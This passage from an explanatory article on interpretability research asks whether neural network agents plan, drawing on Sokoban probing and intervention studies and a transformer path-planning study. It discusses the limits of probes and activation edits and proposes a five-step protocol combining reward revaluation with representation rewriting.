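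A network that plans well may also fail to detect an impossible step. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained small transformers to find paths through a fixed graph. A network needs the current node's connections and the target to choose the next node, but it must compare the current node with the previous one to detect that the last move was impossible. Ordinary training on correct paths doesn't explicitly teach this comparison. A network could therefore plan competently on its old map and fail to detect that a passage has closed.

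### Where internal evidence falls short

Decoding something from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting requires no planning. The 2024 Sokoban study measured both properties for the same probes:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended (%) | The same, best case (%) |
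|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The agent's own direction is easy to decode, but editing that representation rarely changed what the agent did. The information may still be useful, since a probe may also rely on activity that merely accompanies the plan. In the 2025 study, directly editing the channels for the agent's movement had a success rate of 53.2%, and those channels matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box.

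A large enough edit puts the network into a state that never arises in normal operation, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it usually works. Bush and colleagues found that success rose with the strength of the edit and then fell, and Taufeeque and colleagues reported that strong edits could make the agent act at random. Even a moderate edit may leave contradictory information on neighboring squares.

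Researchers can also miss a plan if they look for the wrong thing inside the network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the Sokoban agent doesn't compare several plans by value, partly because their probe for a plan's value had failed. A year later, they described competing routes and argued that the strength of the route channels works somewhat like a value. Failing to decode a plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Sokoban is also a favorable case for finding plans, since the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the researchers knew where to look.

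### A combined protocol

A revaluation test and an intervention can each cover a weakness of the other. One way to combine them has five steps:

1. Change a reward in a way that can reach the agent, and check that the agent has registered it.
2. Return the agent to an earlier state and record its choice without feedback.
3. Decode, before it acts, which outcome it is heading for. Train the probe on other episodes and compare it with a probe that sees only the input.
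4. Rewrite the decoded outcome, using the smallest edit that works, and compare the result with random edits of the same size.
5. See whether the agent now heads for the rewritten outcome by a route that fits the current environment.

The last step guards against confusing outcomes with actions. In the small environment, right leads to Y, so a probe that appears to decode "heading for Y" may only be decoding "about to turn right". To separate the two, the experimenter can let the agent learn that the exits have been swapped, so that L leads to Y and R to X, and then write the "heading for Y" representation into the network. The agent will go left if it chooses its actions to reach the predicted outcome, but will still go right if the representation only encodes the action.

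| Choice after the reward change | Decoded outcome | Effect of rewriting it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | New | Choice follows | The predicted outcome guides the choice |
| Correct | New | None | Something else guides the choice, such as stored values |
| Wrong | Old | Choice follows | The agent plans with outdated information |
| Wrong | New | None | The prediction is right but the policy doesn't use it |

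The Dreamer-type agent that kept its world model and lost its skills might produce the last pattern. An agent that shows the first pattern could still be either searching when it acts or reading from a successor representation. The corridor levels could help tell these apart, because a search should take longer when the relevant outcome is further away, while reading a stored prediction should take about the same time at any distance.

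Running this protocol on the Sokoban agent would first require a change to its training levels, such as coloring each target according to its current reward and varying the colors between levels so that the network learns to use them. The experimenter could then freeze the weights, recolor one target after the agent has formed a plan, and check whether the decoded route switches to another target before the box moves toward it.
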